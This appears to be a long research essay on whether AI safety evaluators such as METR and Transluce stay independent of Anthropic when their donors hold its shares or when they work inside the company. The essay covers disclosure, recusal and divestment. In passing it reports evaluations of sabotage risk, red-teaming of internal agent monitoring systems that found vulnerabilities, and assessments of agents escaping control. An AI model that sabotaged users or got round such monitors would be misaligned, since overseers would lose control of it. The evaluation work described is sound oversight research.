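The simplest explanation for Coefficient's refusal to fund PauseAI US is that the application was weak, and SFF's decision supports this. Although Tallinn wants a halt, the SFF panel that recommended $1.56 million for MIRI did not recommend a main-round grant for PauseAI US. His advisers apparently had doubts about the group or saw better uses for the money. They may also have shared a bias with Coefficient's staff, since many of them come from the same circles. Some individual donors disagreed with both funders, including one who gave PauseAI US $90,000.

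Political risk fits Elmore's first explanation and Good Ventures' record with conservative groups. Foundations also can't legally give to political campaigns, as *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* notes in its list of work that Good Ventures doesn't fund. That rule covers election campaigns and would not have prevented a grant to educate the public about a pause.

Sincere disagreement over strategy is harder to separate from Anthropic's influence. A grantmaker who has friends at the company and admires its plans may honestly conclude that a pause is a bad idea, but no one, including him, can be sure what he would have thought without those friends.

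Financial interest alone doesn't explain the record well, because donors with financial ties to AI companies have also funded groups that want to restrict those companies. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm backed SB 1047, and Tallinn funds MIRI despite owning Anthropic shares.

But Tallinn is only one donor, and an unusual one, because he feared AI long before he bought the shares and lets outside advisers propose his grants. Open Philanthropy's staff also had family and professional ties to Anthropic that he lacks. If Anthropic did influence Open Philanthropy's decision about a pause, the comparison with Tallinn suggests it was more likely through those ties than through Moskovitz's shares.

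Moskovitz has called for a slowdown and moved at least some of his shares to a nonprofit, so a grant to PauseAI US now could reflect either a change of mind or a smaller financial interest. A better test would compare PauseAI US with a protest group of similar size and quality whose demands would not hurt Anthropic financially. If Coefficient had funded that group and refused PauseAI US, neither quality nor a general dislike of protest could easily explain the difference.

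### Anthropic's staff as the next donors

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, denies that it works for one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He added that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Berger knows who pays for Coefficient, but his denial is weak evidence about influence, because he would presumably say the same if Anthropic's interests did affect some grants. The denial is also a better guide to past grants than to future ones. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much money would come, since the donors are individuals. Grants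 officers who hope to advise those donors have a reason not to offend them, regardless of what Moskovitz does with his own shares.

Coefficient has made grants easier to approve. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This gives a well-connected manager fewer chances to block a grant to a critic of Anthropic, but it also leaves fewer colleagues to notice a conflict of interest.

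Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, acknowledged the same problem in early 2026. He wrote that many of the company's employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review it, as Transformer reported. Anthropic's new scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A nonprofit that owns no shares could technically meet that rule even if its staff hoped for donations from the people whose work they were reviewing.

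His statement is credible because it is inconvenient for his employer, but it is a prediction about donations, not evidence that any reviewer has been lenient with Anthropic. Few possible recipients had prepared for such donations. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, MIRI and the research group FAR AI had no published conflict-of-interest policies on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, though it thought MIRI and PauseAI were unlikely to be offered much of the money anyway.

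## METR inside Anthropic: one evaluator's independence examined

METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but some of its donors have ties to Anthropic's shares, and six of its staff have worked inside the company since October 2026. The blogger SE Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. In November, Joe Bak-Coleman argued more broadly against evaluators with such donors. Both question who pays evaluators and how close their staff are to AI companies, and Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away METR's access. These are separate problems, and METR's position is much stronger on money than on access.

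METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, which has doubled about every seven months for six years, according to METR's *Why donate?*. It also reviews companies' risk reports and looks for weaknesses in the systems they use to monitor their agents.

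METR helped invent the kind of policy it now checks by prototyping a way for developers to tie their safeguards to what their models can do. In September 2023 it explained why it found such policies promising, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that same month. METR's reputation therefore depends partly on whether these policies work, which could make it lenient towards Anthropic's version or angry when Anthropic weakens it.

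### Money

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Its first large grant, in 2024, came from the Audacious Project, a funding programme at the conference organiser TED. It also names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies.

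Anthropic-linked money or benefits could still reach METR in several ways:

| Route | Link to Anthropic | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn owns shares | Documented: $548,000 recommended in 2025, of which $428,000 was a matching pledge |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt invested in 2021 | Documented as a donor; METR's list gives no sum |
| Individuals from Jane Street | The firm bought shares in 2024 | Documented as donors; METR's list gives no sums |
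| A RAND programme | Coefficient Giving funds the programme | Gyges reports $10 million; no proof that Coefficient meant it for METR |
| Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent | Open Philanthropy funded the centre | Reported by Gyges; METR left the centre in 2023 |
| Pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's | Anthropic's staff could give to them | The funds are documented donors; Anthropic money in them is only a possibility |
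| Gifts from Anthropic's staff | They own shares | METR now refuses them |
| Free use of Claude | Anthropic provides it | Documented; METR's website gives no value |

Tallinn's contribution is too small to matter much. The whole 2025 recommendation equals 0.8 per cent of $71 million, and the part that did not depend on other donors is less than 0.2 per cent.

If METR counted the RAND money in the same total, it would make up about 14 per cent. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave the money to RAND, a large research institute, on the understanding that it would end up at METR, but admits that this is unproven. A more ordinary explanation is that METR and RAND had already worked together on the project that the Audacious Project funded. Either way, METR's public list of supporters includes "many others" but doesn't name RAND or Coefficient Giving. The list should include the grant if Gyges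 is right that it was $10 million.

METR could carry on without the money from Tallinn and RAND, so a threat by either to withdraw it would have little force. It is harder to judge Schmidt and the Jane Street donors without knowing how much they gave. The $71 million does not fit well with the Moloch essay's prediction that METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, but that prediction runs until 2031, and testing it would require budget figures for the other evaluators.

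METR has also turned down what could have become its largest source of income. In a post from about 2025, its founder Beth Barnes said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, but would exclude senior decision-makers and keep such gifts below half of its funding. METR now accepts no gifts made by AI company employees or at their direction. Anthropic's staff and the company's matching scheme may have about $100 billion to give away, so this refusal is good evidence that METR takes its independence seriously.

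The wording may not cover indirect gifts. An Anthropic engineer could give to a pooled fund whose managers then decided to fund METR without consulting her. No public evidence shows that this has happened, and it would be a much weaker tie than a direct gift.

Gyges makes a stronger argument about tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free tokens for its research, which Gyges thinks are worth millions of dollars. Barnes acknowledged the problem in her post, noting that several companies gave METR free access even when it was not running an evaluation for them. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, but if they weren't free, it would have to buy them with donations. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supplied tokens too, so METR has a reason to stay on good terms with the whole industry rather than to favour Anthropic.

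### What Anthropic agreed to

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He committed Anthropic to starting without waiting for its competitors.

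Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and office space, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic's announcement also set a standard of independence under which evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Taken literally, the equity rule covers shares held by the evaluator, not by its donors, so Tallinn's stake would not disqualify METR. Operational dependence is harder to avoid, because a team that works in Anthropic's office on Anthropic's computers needs the company's continued permission to do that work.

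METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic says it has no veto. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and decides whether a passage belongs in one of them, EconoTimes reported. METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

### The paid evaluator

Anthropic has a very different arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm. It announced the deal on 18 September 2026 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended.

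*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The company acknowledged that money from a common pool or from governments would be better, but said neither source existed yet. That was candid, but it does not make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic. Anthropic could have offered its billion to start such a pool, although someone else would have had to run it.

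Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. A harsh report on Claude could make Accenture's clients nervous. But Accenture would suffer if it recommended a model that then did serious damage. It therefore has some reason to find faults early, though less reason to publish them.

Anthropic's share of the investment averages $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its six-month drive. The evaluator with the more obvious financial conflict may therefore end up with far more people and equipment.

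### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For the first review, METR saw unredacted internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough, so a reviewer who wanted to please the company could have approved them with only minor suggestions.

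In the section on automated research in its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR read five passages withheld from the public and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sent the company more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the report did not adequately support this, partly because of a staff survey with 16 respondents. METR published its own review in May, along with an updated version that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make (METR, 2026).

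Something similar had happened in March with a report on sabotage, the risk that a model might secretly work against its users. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated 11 February, then a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. Such private exchanges could let a company fix weak points before anyone else learned of them. METR reduced that problem by publishing both reviews and listing the differences between them.

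METR's most inconvenient disagreement with Anthropic came on 5 November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Six METR staff depended on Anthropic for access at the time.

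METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion both times, and its criticism was about the evidence or the threshold. A suspicious reader could say that METR disagrees with Anthropic about everything except the judgement where disagreement would hurt the company most, while a charitable reader could say that the risk really was low. These reviews can't settle which reading is right, because METR has not yet faced a case in which it thought a model was too dangerous and Anthropic wanted to keep using it.

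METR has done similar work at Anthropic and OpenAI, which allows a rough comparison. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and also found several. These summaries show no obvious favouritism, though they don't include a comparison of how serious the vulnerabilities were.

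### Personal ties

METR has ties that would remain even if it replaced all its donors. It has disclosed social ties to AI companies' employees. Gyges points out that METR also thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work, and that several of its prominent employees used to hold important jobs at Coefficient Giving. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Coefficient, is now on METR's technical staff.

Gyges predicts that METR's staff at Anthropic would mostly spend time with their friends, or their boss's friends. That seems exaggerated, given the published disagreements. Friendship could still affect smaller decisions that never appear in a review, such as whether to believe an engineer's explanation or ask for the data behind it.

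METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. For the work inside Anthropic, readers most need to know about the six people with access. They can't tell from a general statement about "some METR staff" whether any of the six has lived with, dated or worked for someone at the company. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts and publish the results. This seems a good idea, and a group with $71 million in commitments could easily afford it.

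Bak-Coleman focuses more on how people and money move between AI companies, charities and evaluators than on particular friendships. He notes, for example, that METR board member Rajiv Dattani was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. This example is weak because it links two evaluators and involves no AI company. But it does suggest that the two evaluators might share blind spots, so a second opinion from Transluce may be less independent of METR's than it looks.

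His test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the whole arrangement. That is a fair test of legitimacy, but it would probably exclude many of the people who know enough to check METR's findings.

The prospect of a job at Anthropic creates another tie. Barnes wrote that METR hires people who might otherwise work at frontier AI companies and has trouble competing with those companies on pay. An evaluator who impresses Anthropic could probably earn much more by moving there. But someone who has already turned down that salary to work for a nonprofit is less likely than most to be considering the move.

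### Access that Anthropic can withdraw

Amodei's comparison with banks is misleading in one important respect. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their report. As Gyges points out, METR has no comparable authority, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic announced the terms a month after Gyges wrote. They address part of the criticism by letting METR publish without a veto, but they do not give METR a legal right to stay.

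For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that their internal AI agents would escape control. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process, which allowed them to withdraw without public disclosure. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company took part and dropped out.

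Removing METR after a critical review would embarrass Anthropic, particularly because the company has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Anthropic could more easily respond slowly to METR's questions or give the next sensitive project to another evaluator. Besides Accenture, it works with the nonprofit SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Using more evaluators should increase scrutiny, but it also makes each one easier to replace.

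The redactions in November show a different limit. Anthropic said that the evidence it removed from METR's assessment of its AI research was confidential and could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of what it means. The personal ties therefore matter more than they would if anyone could repeat the analysis.

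The team has only six people, which limits what they can do with their access. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The team can investigate a few questions well, but they can't watch everything the company does, and Gyges doubts that they could even keep a record of it.

METR does not appear to have replied directly to Gyges or Bak-Coleman. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. That earlier position is close to Gyges's, so it is odd that Amodei chose METR as his example of an evaluator acting like a bank supervisor. Gyges blames METR for not correcting Amodei.

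The nearest thing to a correction was *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published nine days after Gyges's post. Cotra, speaking only for herself, thinks outside groups should aim to verify companies' commitments, but that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can compare accounts with established rules, but METR often has to decide what the rules should be during the review. A government inspector with unlimited access would have the same difficulty.

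EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December, ways governments could help evaluators of this kind. The proposal should cover who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. A legal right for evaluators to enter and stay would address Gyges's objection about access far better than new donors would.

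## Disclosure, recusal, divestment and changing who pays

METR refuses some gifts, discloses many of its ties and tells readers when Anthropic has redacted a report. Donors and other grantees combine remedies differently. They can publicly disclose a conflict of interest, recuse themselves from a decision, divest shares, decline money or have someone else pay. Researchers have run good experiments only on disclosure and changing who pays.

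### What donors and grantees disclose

Disclosure leaves a conflict of interest in place but lets readers allow for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies, recommends disclosure because it makes possible bias easier to see and manage. A reader who knows that Tallinn owns Anthropic shares can check SaferAI's reasons for scoring Anthropic above OpenAI on governance.

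Public disclosure varies a lot. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists its grants and how much each panel of advisers recommended. Moskovitz and Tuna have not named the nonprofit that received their Anthropic stake, and Coefficient Giving no longer routinely publishes disclosures like the one that accompanied its 2017 grant to OpenAI. METR names many of its supporters but does not say how much they gave.

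Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models and builds tools for studying them, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. It received nothing directly from AI companies.

Those percentages are far more useful than a list of names. A reader of METR's list can't tell whether Schmidt Sciences supplied 1 per cent of METR's budget or 30 per cent. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* similarly criticises the panel for naming its funders without giving amounts.

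Even Transluce's figures are incomplete, because Transluce counts a donor as a company employee only if the donor worked there at the time of the gift. The figures would omit an engineer who left Anthropic in March and donated shares in April, as well as an outside investor such as Tallinn.

Late disclosure can do more harm than the tie itself. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test run by Epoch AI, and had access to most of its problems. Epoch revealed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the test, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about it. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder to be able to tell the mathematicians.

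### Experiments on disclosure

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire is an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore recruited 147 students and had some of them estimate how much money was in jars of coins. These estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. The other students were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggested value.

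Cain and his colleagues paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator's guess was. They paid other advisers more if the estimator guessed too high, and told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

| What the adviser gained from | Adviser's average suggestion | Estimator's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
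| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Estimators discounted the advice more after a disclosure. Their guesses averaged $6.02 below the suggestions, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know about the conflict. But the extra $2.67 did not offset the $4.00 by which advisers had raised their suggestions. Some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected a discount, and others may have felt it was acceptable to mislead an estimator who had been warned.

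Later experiments suggest that the result depends on what else advisers and recipients can do. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who had to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when recipients could punish a biased adviser. An AI evaluator is more like these advisers than like a student who meets an estimator once, because it can refuse a gift and would suffer for years if readers caught it slanting a report.

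It may also matter who discloses a conflict. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people sometimes felt more pressure to follow advice after an adviser admitted a conflict, because ignoring the advice looked like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict. This supports Gyges's suggestion that an accounting firm, rather than METR, should publish METR's conflicts.

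Readers can also overreact to disclosure. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials, and randomly varied each trial's quality and stated funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a drug company as when it was the US National Institutes of Health, and doctors marked down rigorous industry-funded trials as much as weak ones. If people treated AI reports the same way, a careful evaluation by a group funded by Tallinn would lose as much credibility as a sloppy one.

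Disclosure may also have no effect. In an experiment by Leslie John and colleagues (2019), a medical journal showed authors' conflict-of-interest statements to a randomly chosen group of its reviewers. Those reviewers gave papers an average score of 2.74 on a five-point scale, and the others gave 2.70, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reviewers were experts who had volunteered to judge the work, so an ordinary reader of an AI safety report probably won't make much better use of a footnote about donors.

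### Standing aside from decisions

Recusal moves a decision from someone with an interest in it to someone without one. SFF's rule keeps advisers, such as MIRI's two leaders, from funding their own groups. Coefficient Giving's policy is internal, so outsiders usually can't tell who, if anyone, recused themselves from one of its grants.

Publishers and evaluators have similar rules. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars reporters from directly covering an AI company that employs their spouse. Transluce removes anyone who works for an AI company, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluations of that company's models. It counts interests held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. This rule would stop Karnofsky from evaluating Claude but would allow a former housemate of Dario Amodei to do so, unless Transluce chose to be stricter than its minimum.

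Some evidence on the effect of recusal comes from medicine. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of expert panels that advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs. At least one member disclosed a conflict of interest at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of members recused themselves. Excluding the votes of members with conflicts would have made most margins less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

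Recusal could matter more at Coefficient, where a typical grant needs just one person besides the investigator to actively agree. One biased vote out of two has more weight than one out of twelve. Who takes over the decision also matters. If a manager with a spouse at Anthropic hands it to an employee who reports to him, the employee will probably know roughly what he wants.

Recusal doesn't help when everyone has the same financial interest. Suppose a foundation keeps most of its endowment in Anthropic shares and receives an application from a group that wants to halt AI training. An officer who is married to an Anthropic engineer recuses herself. Her replacement has no personal connection to the company, but his grant budget will shrink if the campaign succeeds, as will his manager's. The work of everyone else on the staff would be affected too, so the foundation could ask an outside panel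 to decide, or sell the shares.

SFF's rule has the same limitation, because it applies to the advisers and not to Tallinn. He owns the shares and can adjust the final grants. To recuse himself, he would have to accept the software's result for any group that assesses Anthropic or campaigns about it. He would give up little, since he already lets outsiders propose the grants, and readers would no longer have to wonder whether he had cut such a group's grant.

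### Selling the shares or giving them away

Divestment is meant to remove the financial interest itself, but its effect depends on where the shares go. One can test this by asking who still gains when the share price rises.

| Method | Donor's private gain | Grantees' gain | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell and buy unrelated investments | Ends | Ends | Friendships and beliefs |
| Give to a charity that sells | Ends | Ends | Donor may advise on grants |
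| Give to a charity that keeps the shares | Ends | Continues | Donor may also influence when to sell |
| Put into a blind trust | Continues until the trustee sells | Continues if the trust pays for grants | Donor knows what went in |

In a blind trust, a trustee manages someone's investments without telling them what it buys or sells. Some American officials use one, and it works well for a politician with a mixed portfolio, who gradually loses track of what she owns. It would do little for Tallinn, who would know that most of his fortune was in Anthropic until the trustee had sold the stake. A private foundation can hardly use one, because it has to list its investments in a public tax return.

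The other methods would affect the imaginary safety group with a $10 million budget differently. Each 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price reduces its income by 0.78 per cent. If its main foundation sold its Anthropic shares and bought assets unrelated to AI, that loss would drop to 0.30 per cent, all of it from employees' donor-advised funds. If a billionaire had given the foundation those shares to end his own conflict of interest, and the foundation kept them, the loss would still be 0.78 per cent.

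Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of $500 million in Anthropic shares to a nonprofit passes the part of the test about private gain, at least for the shares they moved. Whether it passes the rest depends on what the nonprofit did with the shares, which they have not disclosed. If the nonprofit still holds them and funds AI safety work, its grantees can hope for more funding when Anthropic does well. In that case, the transfer removed the couple's own conflict of interest but not their grantees' conflict, which is the one that matters to readers of the grantees' reports.

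Donors have two serious replies to the demand that they sell their shares. One is that shareholders can vote for safety. This is not a strong argument for someone who owns 1 per cent of a company, and it is weaker still at Anthropic, where the founders control most of the general vote.

The reply about future grants is much better. If Moskovitz and Tuna had sold a $500 million stake in early 2025, the charity would have missed a gain of more than $7 billion by late November 2026. That is about 20 times what Open Philanthropy is estimated to have given to AI safety from 2017 to 2024. Nobody could have known this at the time, and the shares might have collapsed, but a donor who expected Anthropic to grow had an honest reason to wait.

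But only a few dozen people work seriously on choosing AI safety grants, so another billion dollars would do less good than the first. Public distrust of an evaluator, meanwhile, reduces the value of all its work. A donor also doesn't have to sell everything. A foundation could keep its Anthropic shares to pay for malaria nets and fund AI evaluators only from a separate pot that holds none. Fixing the size of that pot in advance would stop the evaluators' grants from rising or falling with the share price.

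None of the main safety donors is known to have sold a large Anthropic stake to remove a conflict, so nobody can compare what grantees wrote before and after such a sale. The nearest evidence is the Moody's study, which found that ratings became more favourable after the investors' interest began. That makes it plausible that favouritism would fade once an interest ended, but Moody's analysts worked for a company that those investors partly owned, so the finding may not apply to grantees.

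### What American tax law encourages

Tax makes giving shares to charity more attractive than selling them first. If an American donor sells $100 million of shares that cost him almost nothing, federal tax of up to 23.8 per cent could leave him with about $76 million, before any deduction for giving the proceeds to charity. If he gives the shares to a private foundation and it sells them, it pays 1.39 per cent and keeps $98.6 million. A donor-advised fund normally pays no tax on the sale. Giving the shares to a charity that promptly sells them is therefore usually the cleanest and cheapest way to divest. Tallinn lives in Estonia, so these rates are a poor guide to his taxes.

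Before Anthropic's listing, tax law also treated gifts of its shares differently depending on who received them. A donor who gives shares in a private company to a private foundation can generally deduct only what the donor paid for them, but a donor who gives them to a donor-advised fund can deduct their full market value. In 2025 this gave Moskovitz and Tuna a tax reason to prefer a donor-advised fund to Good Ventures, but they may not have needed the deduction, so it doesn't show which they chose.

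Several rules limit what a private foundation may own, but they put little pressure on it to sell a small stake in a very large company:

- A foundation and its insiders together normally can't hold more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock. A foundation that owns no more than 2 per cent is exempt, which would cover a stake the size of the couple's transfer.
- A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift has five years to dispose of the excess, and the tax authority can allow five more.
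- Foundations pay a penalty for investments that endanger their charitable purpose, but this does not normally apply to shares that somebody gave them.
- A foundation can't sell shares to its own main donor, even at a fair price.

The 20 per cent limit could affect Anthropic's founders if they set up a foundation together, because they jointly control most of the general vote. But the limit is normally based on votes for directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the directors, so it is unclear whether the founders' holdings would exceed it. The same limit applies to donor-advised funds.

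State law gives charities a stronger reason to sell. In most states, a charity's managers must diversify its investments unless special circumstances make the charity better off not doing so. Expecting Anthropic to keep growing is a weak justification for keeping three-quarters of an endowment in one company.

A private foundation must pay out roughly 5 per cent of its investment assets each year, which makes its grantees more dependent on the share price. The minimum is $25 million on a $500 million holding, and would be $385 million on the $7.7 billion that Bass (2026) attributes to Good Ventures. The foundation would then have to spend $360 million more each year on grants and expenses, unless it had already been spending well above the minimum.

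### Refusing gifts

A group can avoid a conflict by turning the money down, but the policies differ on whose money they cover.

| Group | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses cash; accepts free tokens | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses it from frontier developers | Does not currently accept |
| Transluce | May accept it and disclose it; none in 2025 | Accepts; 38 per cent of revenue in 2025 |
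| Epoch AI | Accepts | No rule reported |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | No rule reported | No published policy in March 2026 |

METR moved in stages from the looser rule that Barnes once described to its present ban on gifts from AI company employees. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it refused money from company executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter. METR adopted the full ban as company employees were becoming rich, so the ban will probably cost it a lot of money.

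Epoch AI, by contrast, mainly publishes data and forecasts about AI. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists Google among the large companies it works with. It prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, partly because they can tell it what is worth studying. Such partnerships are reasonable for a forecaster, but less so for a group that scores its partners' models.

Transluce is the hardest case. Its donors at Anthropic gave more than five times as much as its donors at OpenAI, and it evaluates both companies' models. The gifts were unrestricted, and Transluce says it accepts no funding that gives a donor editorial control. It owns no shares in AI companies. Still, it would probably have to dismiss staff if it lost 32 per cent of its revenue. Nobody has shown that its reports favour Claude, and its openness would at least let researchers check whether they do.

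Refusing money can weaken a group. If METR turns away gifts from AI company employees and a less cautious evaluator accepts them, that evaluator can hire more people and may be doing most of the evaluations in five years. Donors without AI shares would have to replace the money METR refused.

None of these policies clearly excludes a donor who owns AI shares but has never worked for an AI company. METR accepts grants recommended by Tallinn's fund, and Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes, depends mainly on Coefficient Giving. An organization that refuses gifts can also still depend on AI companies for access. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and argues that METR's later effort to find other donors moved the problem without solving it, because companies still choose whether to give METR access.

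Free computing has a similar drawback. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve projects that evaluated AI in Africa. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, money or model access they relied on had at most partial independence. The paper counts a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because the funder can't withdraw it at will, but counts a company's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that reasoning, a five-year grant from a donor with AI shares may leave an evaluator more independent than free credits that a company could cancel next month.

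### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, has written a common standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The standard's first-named author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce. Under AEF-1, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended questions to a model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They must have enough time and computing power to explore, and they must control the scope of the work, the methods and how they present the results.

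AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and use a checklist to disclose any conflicts that bear on the evaluation. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on bias in face recognition. The letter asks that evaluators not belong to frontier companies, have no other significant business with them and take no reward that depends on the findings. Accenture, which makes heavy use of Anthropic's programming tool, seems to fail the condition about other business. The letter also calls for funding that would continue after an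 unflattering report, but it sets no minimum condition on what an evaluator's donors own.

On 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has many loopholes, including one that lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose father invested in the company under review and also funds the evaluator through a charity. The evaluator's sister still works at the company and offers him a job during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman writes that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these ties.

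AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts can fairly be read to cover them all, but general duties are easy to overlook. Transluce's policy, written to meet one of AEF-1's requirements, specifically promises to disclose money from AI companies and their employees. Suppose a group gets 5 per cent of its budget from a junior Anthropic engineer and 40 per cent from a foundation with $5 billion of Anthropic shares. A policy worded like Transluce's would clearly require the group to disclose the engineer's money, but whether it had to disclose the foundation's would depend on someone's judgement of what is relevant.

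The evaluator may not know what its donors own. A simple fix would be to ask anyone who supplies more than, say, 5 per cent of its budget to disclose their holdings in AI companies, using broad ranges. Some donors would refuse, and the evaluator could then report that.

Bak-Coleman's other examples come from real evaluations. AEF-1's employment question covers only jobs that evaluators hold with the company at the time, not past or prospective ones, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR's own disclosures show that one evaluator on its pre-listing assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the answer to the AEF-1 question was still "No". METR went beyond the checklist by telling readers about the talks, but it would have been safer to take that person off the project.

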